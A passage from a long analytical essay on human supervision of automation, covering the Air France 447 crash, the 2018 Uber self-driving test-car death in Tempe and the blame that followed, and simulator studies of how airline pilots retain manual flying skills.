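Later the stall warning stopped for a different reason. The sensors that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to give a reliable reading, so the designers prevented false alarms by having the computers ignore them when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. But flight 447 was falling so steeply, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, that its measured speeds dropped below 60 knots and the warning stopped while the plane was still stalled.

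When the flying pilot correctly pushed the stick forward, the angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid again and the stall warning returned. A pilot going by the sound would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. This was worse than an ordinary silent failure because the alarm discouraged the correct response.

The flaw in the stall warning can't explain how the stall began, because the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without a break. The warning returned ten times during the rest of the flight, and the BEA linked two of those returns to the pilot pulling back on the stick rather than lowering the nose. The flaw may have misled the captain more, because the warning stopped just as he entered the cockpit and he had not seen the climb.

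### What the crew had to do

Both copilots noticed the disconnection at once and called out the loss of speed information within seconds. But they never mentioned the stall, and the BEA could not establish whether they had noticed the stall warning. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and people busy with visual information can fail to hear an alarm. Training had not prepared the copilots for an unexpected failure. Pilots in a simulator usually knew which failure was coming, and Air France pilots told investigators that the exercise on lost speeds involved little or no surprise.

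To diagnose the problem, the crew had to connect the missing speeds with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which tells pilots to switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust. Neither copilot called for it, though both had practised it in a simulator, the flying pilot four months earlier and the monitoring pilot six. The exercise was set just after take-off, in the normal mode and without alarms. On flight 447 the same fault produced a stream of messages about other systems, including one that gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The flying pilot came to suspect that they were flying too fast, reduced thrust and tried to extend the speed brakes.

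He may also have made a mode error. The monitoring pilot read out the change to alternate law, but the BEA thought the flying pilot might not have understood what it meant and might still have believed the aircraft could not stall. The BEA also thought he had probably followed the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and later reappeared automatically, indicating a climb. If he followed them despite the stall warning, he made a commission error. Following the airspeed procedure would have prevented this error, because it requires the pilot to switch the flight director off.

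Both copilots had little experience of flying the aircraft by hand at that height. They had practised approaching a stall in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the smaller A320, in 1998 and 2004. Those sessions took place at low altitude, and the pilots expected the stall warning. They did not repeat the exercise when they converted to the A330 or in their regular refresher training. Airbus's training manual described practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as unnecessary because the aircraft had protections.

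In the three months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 191 hours, eight take-offs and seven landings, more than enough to satisfy a rule like the American one, which counts take-offs and landings. But these totals do not measure practice in flying by hand in cruise, and the BEA wrote of "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude".

The crew's coordination also broke down. The captain had implied that the flying pilot was his deputy, but did not say so in front of both copilots, and the more experienced monitoring pilot gradually took the lead. He noticed the climb and asked his colleague to descend, but gave no target for pitch or altitude and then went back to the messages. Each pilot had his own sidestick, and at night neither could easily see how the other was moving his. The flying pilot never explained what he was trying to do. At one point the monitoring pilot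 took control, but his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so.

All three pilots had taken standard courses in working as a crew, but the airline had no specific course to prepare two copilots to manage without a captain. Its instructors also had no common standard for judging teamwork, so they could not compare crews objectively.

### Crews who recovered

The BEA studied 13 other flights on which A330s or the similar A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on every one, and the stall warning sounded on nine. All 13 crews kept control. The aircraft's altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, except in five deliberate descents that followed a stall warning, the largest of which was 3,500 feet.

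Those crews were not much better at diagnosing the failure. Four did not recognise that the speeds were unreliable, and the investigators found no sign that any crew had used the procedure. They survived because they kept the nose near its cruise position or descended. Pilots who did not understand the failure could still survive it by avoiding a steep climb.

Startle can produce such a climb. On an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees, higher than flight 447's in the first seconds after its autopilot disconnected. But when the stall warning sounded, the TAM pilots pushed hard forward, and their altitude changed by less than 600 feet. They kept control of the aircraft, though its movements were violent enough to throw around anyone not wearing a seat belt.

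This comparison is biased because the investigators chose flights with crew reports, which ruled out a crash like flight 447. The 13 flights show that crews could recover, but give no reliable estimate of how often one would fail. They also weaken any explanation based only on training or lack of practice, because four of them were Air France flights whose pilots had probably had much the same preparation as the crew of flight 447. A weakness shared by all the crews may have made a crash more likely, but it cannot alone explain why this flight crashed and the others did not.

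### Whether the pilots had forgotten how to fly

All three pilots had learned to recover from a stall in light aircraft, and the flying pilot had held a glider licence since 2001. Lowering the nose is among the first things a student learns about stalls. Because they had once learned the skill, deskilling is a plausible reason they failed to recognise this stall, especially since the industry assumed that pilots would retain the skill for decades with almost no practice. But nobody had tested how well these pilots recognised stalls earlier in their careers, so there is no measured decline.

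The copilots had hardly had a chance to learn to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, so their lack of skill at it looks more like never-skilling than skill lost through automation. The BEA covered both possibilities when it wrote that training practices limited pilots' ability "to acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills".

The flying pilot may also have applied his low-altitude training at the wrong altitude. Pilots learned to respond to an approaching stall by reducing the angle of attack, applying full thrust and losing as little height as possible. The engines have power to spare near the ground but very little at 37,500 feet, where only a descent would have restored the speed. He applied full thrust, checked that he had done so and kept the nose high. The BEA suggested he might have recalled a pitch of 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off. If so, more practice of the same kind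 could have made the mistake more likely.

Startle explains well why the pilot flying first pulled back on the stick, but less well why he kept pulling after the monitoring pilot had asked him to descend. He may still have been trying to climb out of the cloud, as he had wanted to do before the emergency, or he may have been too absorbed in levelling the wings to watch the aircraft's pitch. The BEA could not choose between these and several other explanations.

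Lost flying skill explains the captain's actions less easily than those of the other two pilots. He had almost 11,000 hours, had flown older airliners without the A330's protections and had qualified as a flight instructor, yet he did not identify the stall either. However, he entered the cockpit when the aircraft was already falling, knew nothing of the previous minute and a half, and heard from his two colleagues that they had lost control. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who took time before a shift to learn the state of the plant, he had no time to catch up.

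The evidence most strongly suggests that the crew had to take over in conditions they had not been trained for, and that startle and misleading displays made this harder. Loss of skill may have contributed, mainly by making the stall harder to recognise. Bainbridge's advice to practise manual control would have helped only if the practice had included surprises and flying in alternate law at high altitude. More hand-flying on approaches in clear weather would have helped little.

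### A fault the industry knew about

Airbus and the regulators had known for years that Pitot probes could ice up. In 2001 the French authorities ordered airlines to replace an earlier model on the A330. One permitted replacement was a Thales probe, the type on flight 447, but reports of lost airspeed readings continued. In December 2008 Airbus presented the European regulator, EASA, with 17 cases of temporary blockage on its long-range aircraft since 2003, nine of them from 2008.

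Airbus had recommended a newer Thales probe in 2007. After two incidents, the airline Air Caraïbes decided to fit it to all its A330s, and in 2008 its director asked the French authorities for their position. On 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, EASA concluded that it did not need to make the change compulsory. The newer probe did better in icing tests, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet, so it is uncertain whether the probe would have prevented the crash.

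Airbus classified the loss of speed readings as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", on the grounds that crews were trained in the procedure. However, the BEA found no sign that anyone used that procedure on the 13 flights it studied. The safety case relied on crews following the procedure, but nobody had checked whether they did. To check, Airbus or EASA would have had to look at how crews behaved when the fault occurred without warning, not just at whether each pilot had completed the exercise. Reports from several of the 13 flights were available before the crash.

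### The manslaughter case

The BEA investigates accidents to prevent others and does not assign blame. French prosecutors and victims' families pursued the question of blame in the criminal courts, where Air France and Airbus both denied involuntary manslaughter. A Paris court acquitted both companies in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found the companies had made errors of "imprudence" but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash.

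That test is hard to meet when an operator acts between the fault and the accident. A company can usually argue that a better crew would have coped with the fault, and in this case it could point to crews who had. Each successful recovery therefore makes it easier to blame an operator who fails to recover.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal. It held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). "Solely" goes too far as a description of the physical causes, because the flying pilot's inputs put the aircraft into its climb. It is easier to defend as a judgement about prevention, because the companies had years to deal with the probes and the training, while the copilots had 46 seconds before the continuous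 stall warning began.

Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009* (2026) reported that Airbus planned to challenge the verdict, and Štandard's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026) reported the same of Air France. In September 2026 a Paris criminal court also fined Swiftair, the owner of an aircraft that crashed in the Sahel in 2014 with 116 people on board, €225,000, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026).

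## The Uber test car crash in Tempe and who was blamed

After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat but not Uber. By contrast, a French appeal court convicted two companies over an airliner crash in which pilots had made the last mistakes.

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, some distance from the nearest crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph. She died at the scene. The ride-hailing company Uber was using the car to test a driving system it was still developing, which had been in control for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

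### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software then had to classify her, because it used an object's type to predict its path.

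| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Car and driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | None | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two | |
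| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software registers an emergency and holds back braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez turns the wheel |

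Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been. Without past positions it could not calculate her direction, so it usually treated her as standing still. Once it had a direction, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, but she was walking across it. Uber's engineers had also not programmed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely met jaywalkers and practised for them in training.

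The sensors were working and the system reported no fault, but the software failed silently. For more than four seconds, it kept changing its classification of the pedestrian without alerting the driver.

When the software finally registered an emergency, it delayed emergency braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to give the system time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, about the time a person needs to react to a simple sound.

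The delay sounds like the worst part of the design, but removing it would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber had also limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its hardest permitted braking, longer than the time left. If it had started at once, in 1.2 seconds it would have lost about

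½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second

or 8 mph, and hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. The Volvo's brakes could do much better than this. Police tests put its average deceleration on that road at about 9 metres per second squared. Braking that hard from the start would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, slightly less than the distance it had left.

### How one person became the last defence

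Uber accepted these limits because it expected the operator to make up for them. It also relied on the operator when it switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritise commands if Uber's system and Volvo's both sent them.

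Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, its simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the upper limit for the pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had fixed the conflict between the two systems by moving its own radars to another frequency, and it left the Volvo system on.

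Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. According to Wired, the driver called out what was ahead, such as a cyclist or a stop sign, while the other person checked on a laptop that the system had detected it. Uber then replaced the laptop with a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to run more cars.

The second operator had also watched the road, though often looking at the laptop instead, and had given the driver a reason not to use a phone. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photos at the wheel told Wired that they would not have done it with a colleague in the car. The claim is plausible, though they had a motive to make it. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but Uber's crews had to talk to each other about the road, which probably kept them more alert.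 Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, urged executives to put the second operator back.

A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones and fired nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

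On the night of the crash, Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. There are three accounts of what she was looking at, and in all of them she was not watching the road. Streaming service records show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. Her lawyers said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the tablet, but it recorded no input from her at the time.

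Lost skill played no visible part in the crash. Braking for a pedestrian is ordinary driving, and the NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. She made an omission error. It is harder to say how far automation caused her inattention, because people also look at phones when they drive by hand. The cases of the 18 operators suggest that the job encouraged it, as does a 2013 experiment at Google. The company asked employees to supervise self-driving cars on their way to work, and some of them typed on their phones or slept while the car was on the highway. Wired reports that Google ended the trial within weeks.

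### Seconds instead of minutes

The crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes before impact. Pilots at cruising height usually have some time to work out what is wrong, whereas a car at 44 mph covers about 20 metres every second. The crew also had thousands of flying hours and each other's help. Vasquez was alone and had completed a three-week training programme, which is more training than most people get when they buy a car that can steer itself.

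On the aircraft, a loud alarm announced that the autopilot had disconnected. In Tempe the alert came too late to be useful, so the operator had to see the hazard herself and realise that the car was not going to deal with it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with 74 metres to go. At the deceleration that police measured, its stopping distance was

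speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 19.7² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 22 metres

An attentive driver could therefore have travelled for about another 2.6 seconds, or 52 metres, before braking. That is enough time to react for someone who is watching the road and ready to brake.

A supervisor, however, must also decide whether to intervene. The car normally slowed for obstacles by itself, and Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. An operator who sees a pedestrian may therefore wait to see whether the car reacts, and use up the time available for braking. Visual Expert, a website that analyses accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by emphasising how much worse people perform as supervisors than as drivers, then concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. This is a good objection to judging a watchful supervisor by the standard of an ordinary driver, but it helps Vasquez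 less because she looked up only about a second before impact.

In three test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 106 drivers supervise highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car. The car ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But neither these reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented 21 of 76 drivers (28%) from crashing while looking at the object.

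The researchers suggested that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. Most drivers avoided the object, and a garbage bag looks less urgent than a person with a bicycle, so the figure may not apply directly to a crash like the one in Tempe. But unlike most laboratory tests, the experiment tested people on a single surprise after a long, uneventful drive. It also gives reason to doubt that a driver who can see a hazard is ready to take over.

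### Driver monitoring

After the crash, Uber went back to two people in each car. It also installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

Since July 2026 the European Union has required a simpler version in every new car sold there, which warns drivers who look down for about 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. In Tempe such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving Vasquez a little over a second to look up and start braking, which might have been just enough.

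Monitoring could have helped more if it had led someone to step in earlier. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, but only seven glances lasted three seconds or longer, so a system that timed each glance separately would not have flagged most of them. But it would have flagged the earlier 26.5-second glance, and a supervisor who received that report would have had more than 20 minutes to call her in.

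A camera that tracks a driver's gaze can detect distraction, but it would not have flagged the 21 drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues recommended building automation that either does not rely on the driver or makes the driver's role unmistakable. Uber's original design did neither, since it relied on the operator to brake without telling her when she needed to.

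### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this as a metaphor for how people can be blamed after an accident for what an automated system did, even though they had little power to control it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation. In his Observer column *Moral crumple zones*, John Naughton applied the idea to Uber's safety driver, as well as to the pilots of flight 447 and the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

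The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a March letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told NPR that the letter should not be read as an exoneration (reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*).

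The case then went back to the local office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) left open whether the offence would ultimately be a felony or a misdemeanour.

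Uber faced some consequences. It paid settlements to Herzberg's family, Arizona suspended its tests, and the company laid off its test operators in Tempe. But Wired reports that some employees were surprised that no leader lost their job over the death. In the month after Polk's letter, investors put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving division.

Elish's idea fits Vasquez's case less well when it comes to control. She could not control how the software classified a pedestrian or when it would brake, but she had a great deal of control over whether the car hit anyone, because she could take over immediately by touching the brake or turning the wheel. A pilot who has to interpret a misleading stall warning has much less power over the outcome than a driver who only has to look up.

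### The case for holding the driver responsible

At the sentencing, the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had trained her to do that job and had banned using phones at the wheel. Arizona law also forbids watching video while driving. A taxi driver who killed someone after looking down for five seconds could expect to face charges, and the driver of an experimental car presumably owes pedestrians at least as much care.

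Research on vigilance does not excuse Vasquez either, because the people who took Mackworth's clock test were watching for the signals they missed, while she repeatedly looked away for seconds at a time. Flavio Beltran, an operator whom Uber fired for taking a photo, told Wired that her conduct was far worse than his.

But a strong case against Vasquez does not weaken the case against Uber. The company knew that its operators used phones, could have used its cameras to check how often, and still left each operator alone with a system that would not brake hard to make a crash less severe. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Morrison, told the court that everyone involved bore some responsibility, including the state, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg, 12News reported. The NTSB named similar factors but called the operator's inattention the probable cause and Uber's failings contributing factors. Although the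 agency does not assign blame, readers can easily take this order as a ranking of blame, and Newsday described Vasquez's inattention as the "main cause".

The charge against Vasquez was reasonable, and the sentence was fairly lenient for a death. The decision not to charge Uber is harder to defend, because Polk did not explain it and no criminal court examined how the company had designed and staffed its tests. Uber also settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash, avoiding a civil trial that might have set a precedent on liability (Fortune, 2018).

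In a Florida case, a jury blamed both the driver and the carmaker. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's system for partly automated driving, dropped his phone in Key Largo and reached down for it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator, and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

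The driver in the Florida Tesla case was a customer using his own car, while Vasquez was an employee whom Uber had trained, scheduled and filmed. An employer has more power than a carmaker over how its drivers behave, so a jury could reasonably have given Uber a larger share of the fault than Tesla received. The Florida jury held the driver twice as responsible as Tesla, but its verdict still gave Tesla a strong financial reason to change its product. A criminal case against the driver alone puts much less pressure on the company.

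## How well airline pilots keep their flying skills

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot, so studying them can show what happens to skills that people seldom use. The Tempe crash is no guide to this, because braking for a pedestrian is a skill that drivers use every day. Researchers can switch off the automation in a simulator and measure what pilots can still do.

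In the classic 1971 study of how people forget instrument flying, which means flying without a view outside, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, had them stop flying and tested them four months later. The pilots' *hand skills* (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) had held up surprisingly well, but there was a significant decline in their *cognitive skills*, which include remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising that something is wrong. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) see the same distinction in American rules. A pilot without passengers may fly in good weather after almost two years off, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

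Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to decay with disuse, but the 1971 result suggests that they decay at very different speeds. It does not show what happens to airline pilots, who keep flying and could in principle maintain their skills by following what the automation does.

### Boeing 747 pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, all volunteers from American airlines, averaging 17,844 flight hours. The pilots flew a full simulator into Memphis, an airport most of them had never visited, in two sessions totaling about five hours. A second pilot carried out any task they delegated but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

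To test hand-flying skills, the researchers had the pilots fly a programmed route with three levels of automation. In the first, the autopilot flew. In the second, the pilot flew by hand but followed the flight director, while automatic throttles managed the speed. In the third, the pilot flew from the basic instruments without autopilot or flight director, which pilots call flying on *raw data*. All 16 had learned to fly this way in training. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but only two ever practised with everything off.

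The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when a course needle reached the end of its scale. On the way into the airport, pilots missed 8% of assigned speeds on autopilot, 23% with the flight director and 15% on raw data, though these differences could be due to chance. During the 16 raw-data approaches, the sideways needle reached the end of its scale once and the vertical needle twice. The pilots noticed quickly and broke off the approach.

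The pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, the climb away from the runway after a pilot abandons a landing. They missed 2 of 32 assigned speeds in one condition and 12 of 32 (38%) in the other. Casner and colleagues list the 12 misses under raw data in their table but under the flight director in their text. In either condition, that is a high rate for pilots whose hand-flying skills the researchers called mostly intact.

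The more serious errors came when the researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft along it and shows it on a map. Pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do but none still practised. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged by two miles or more where to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.

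The pilots lost track of where they were and what came next, though they still knew how to work the radios. Bainbridge's plant operators built up the same kind of knowledge of their situation before a shift. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns a 747 crew of faulty instruments, then introduced three faults, none of which triggered a warning.

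| Hidden fault | Remarked on a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator is skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, so a lapse of vigilance cannot explain these results. The pilots had trouble deciding which instrument to believe and acting in time. All five who failed to compare the lagging altimeter with the others strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who compared them.

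The airspeed fault was harder still, because no cockpit instrument showed a correct speed. At the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, unlike the flying pilot on flight 447, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two stall warnings before they solved the problem, and the rest had between four and 13.

About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20.0% of the time on autopilot, 11.7% with the flight director and 6.9% on raw data. Mind-wandering had no detectable link with hand-flying errors, but pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

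Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost the skill because they had got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It is also possible that the weaker pilots had always concentrated less and made more mistakes. These pilots had not taken the same tests earlier in their careers, so the study shows that they were poor at certain tasks, but not how much they had declined. Three of them did not recall much training in puzzling instrument readings, so "never-skilling" would be the better word in their case. The seven who at least sometimes practised such puzzles at their airline did no better than the rest, and Casner and colleagues think this may be because the practice covers only a few familiar faults.

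### Short-haul and long-haul crews

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found a clear weakness in hand skills. They tested 126 pilots from one European airline, whose roster department picked them at random. This matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Some flew the Airbus A320 on short routes and others the A340 on long ones. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, analysed the same flights and describe the four groups:

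| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flight hours | Average landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Each pilot approached Munich in a simulator, in gusty wind and with cloud down to 270 feet. Eight minutes before touchdown the autopilot and flight director failed. The pilot then had to follow two radio beams to the runway, one for direction and one for height, by watching two pointers on scales marked in dots. The researchers scored each pilot by

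error = √(average offset² + variability²)

so a pilot who sat steadily to one side of the beam could score the same as one who kept weaving across it.

Pilots who mostly moved the stick in one direction at a time tended to fly more accurately than those who moved it in two directions at once, which instructors advise against on the A320 and A340. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the average sideways error was 0.12 to 0.15 dots in the A320 and 0.24 to 0.28 in the A340, depending on which of these two styles a pilot used. Long-haul pilots more often moved the stick in two directions at once, and they more often left a steady offset uncorrected.

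The strongest predictor of accuracy was whether a pilot flew short or long routes. Age does not explain the gap well, since the long-haul first officers were almost seven years younger than the short-haul captains and had left flight school more recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice matters more than total experience or time since flight school.

The comparison is less informative about automation, because both aircraft are highly automated. Long-haul pilots get little practice at landing mainly because their flights are long, and they would land just as rarely in an older aircraft. The A340 is also more than four times as heavy as the other aircraft and approaches the runway 17 knots faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and gusts may disturb a heavy aircraft less, but the researchers accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of practice from the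 effect of the aircraft.

A more direct test is to compare pilots of more and less automated aircraft. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* that Veillette did this in 1995 and found that pilots used to automation strayed further from the ideal path when they flew by hand. But airlines do not assign pilots to aircraft at random, so this comparison has a similar weakness.

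### Practice in the past month

Ebbatson's doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), avoided comparing pilots of different aircraft by testing 66 pilots who all flew the Boeing 737. They worked for a British low-fares airline and had just passed their annual licence check. In the simulator, they had one working engine and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. They flew an approach in a crosswind and then, because cloud hid the runway, a missed approach.

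The number of hours a pilot had flown made no significant difference to any measure of performance, but recent practice at flying by hand did. Pilots had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the past month, and those who had flown more held a steadier speed on the approach (a correlation of −0.44 between practice and variation in speed). Years spent in less automated aircraft had some effect on how pilots moved the controls, but none on how closely they held their path or speed.

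A correlation of that size accounts for about 19% of the variation between pilots. Ebbatson tested about 70 measures, of which three or four would look significant by chance. Twelve looked significant, so the effect is probably real, though some of the individual results may not be.

Pilots at this airline partly chose how often to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may choose to do it more. The comparison of short-haul and long-haul crews is less affected by this problem because the airline's routes determined how many landings a pilot made, but those crews flew different aircraft. Both studies found recent practice more important than total experience, and this finding is more credible because the studies have different weaknesses.

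Michael Gillen, an American airline captain, reported worse results in *Diminishing Skills?* (2010). Thirty airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing, and an examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 met the standard for an American airline licence. The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre, from less than 2.4 for holding (circling while waiting) to 3.2 for take-off. Yet all the pilots had agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data.

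Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of wide-body aircraft, who mostly fly long routes, and pilots of narrow-body ones. With 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, he could have detected only a large difference, so his finding doesn't necessarily contradict the European result. The wide-body pilots also had more experience with older aircraft, which Gillen thinks may have made up for their fewer landings.

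### Different tests and different standards

Casner's team reported that pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but Haslbeck and Hoermann reported that these skills erode. The findings differ partly because the studies used different standards for acceptable performance.

| Study | Task | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Raw-data approach in a 747 | Needles stay off the end of the scale | Three breaches in 16 approaches |
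| Haslbeck and colleagues | Raw-data approach in an A320 or A340 | Needles stay within one dot | 9 of 57 pilots failed |
| Ebbatson | Approach and missed approach in a 737 on one engine | Examiner's grade of at least 3 out of 5 | 22% of pilots fell short |
| Gillen | Five manoeuvres without a briefing | Examiner's grade of at least 4 out of 5 | Average fell short on all five |

A licence test allows a deviation of one dot from the centre, but Casner's definition of an error requires reaching the end of the scale, normally two dots out, so a pilot could fail the test without making an error by that definition. All three breaches in the 747 would have been failures under the one-dot limit. Two or three of the 16 pilots would therefore have failed, which seems similar to the 16% failure rate among the European crews.

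The 57 pilots in the table were long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. They apparently came from an early stage of the same European project, so they are not independent evidence. Seven of the 27 captains and two of the 30 first officers went outside one dot. With so few failures, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, although the difference in average accuracy was much clearer. Nearly three-quarters of the captains still flew to the licence standard in poor weather, even though they had landed only three or four times in the past month and had left flight school almost 25 years earlier.

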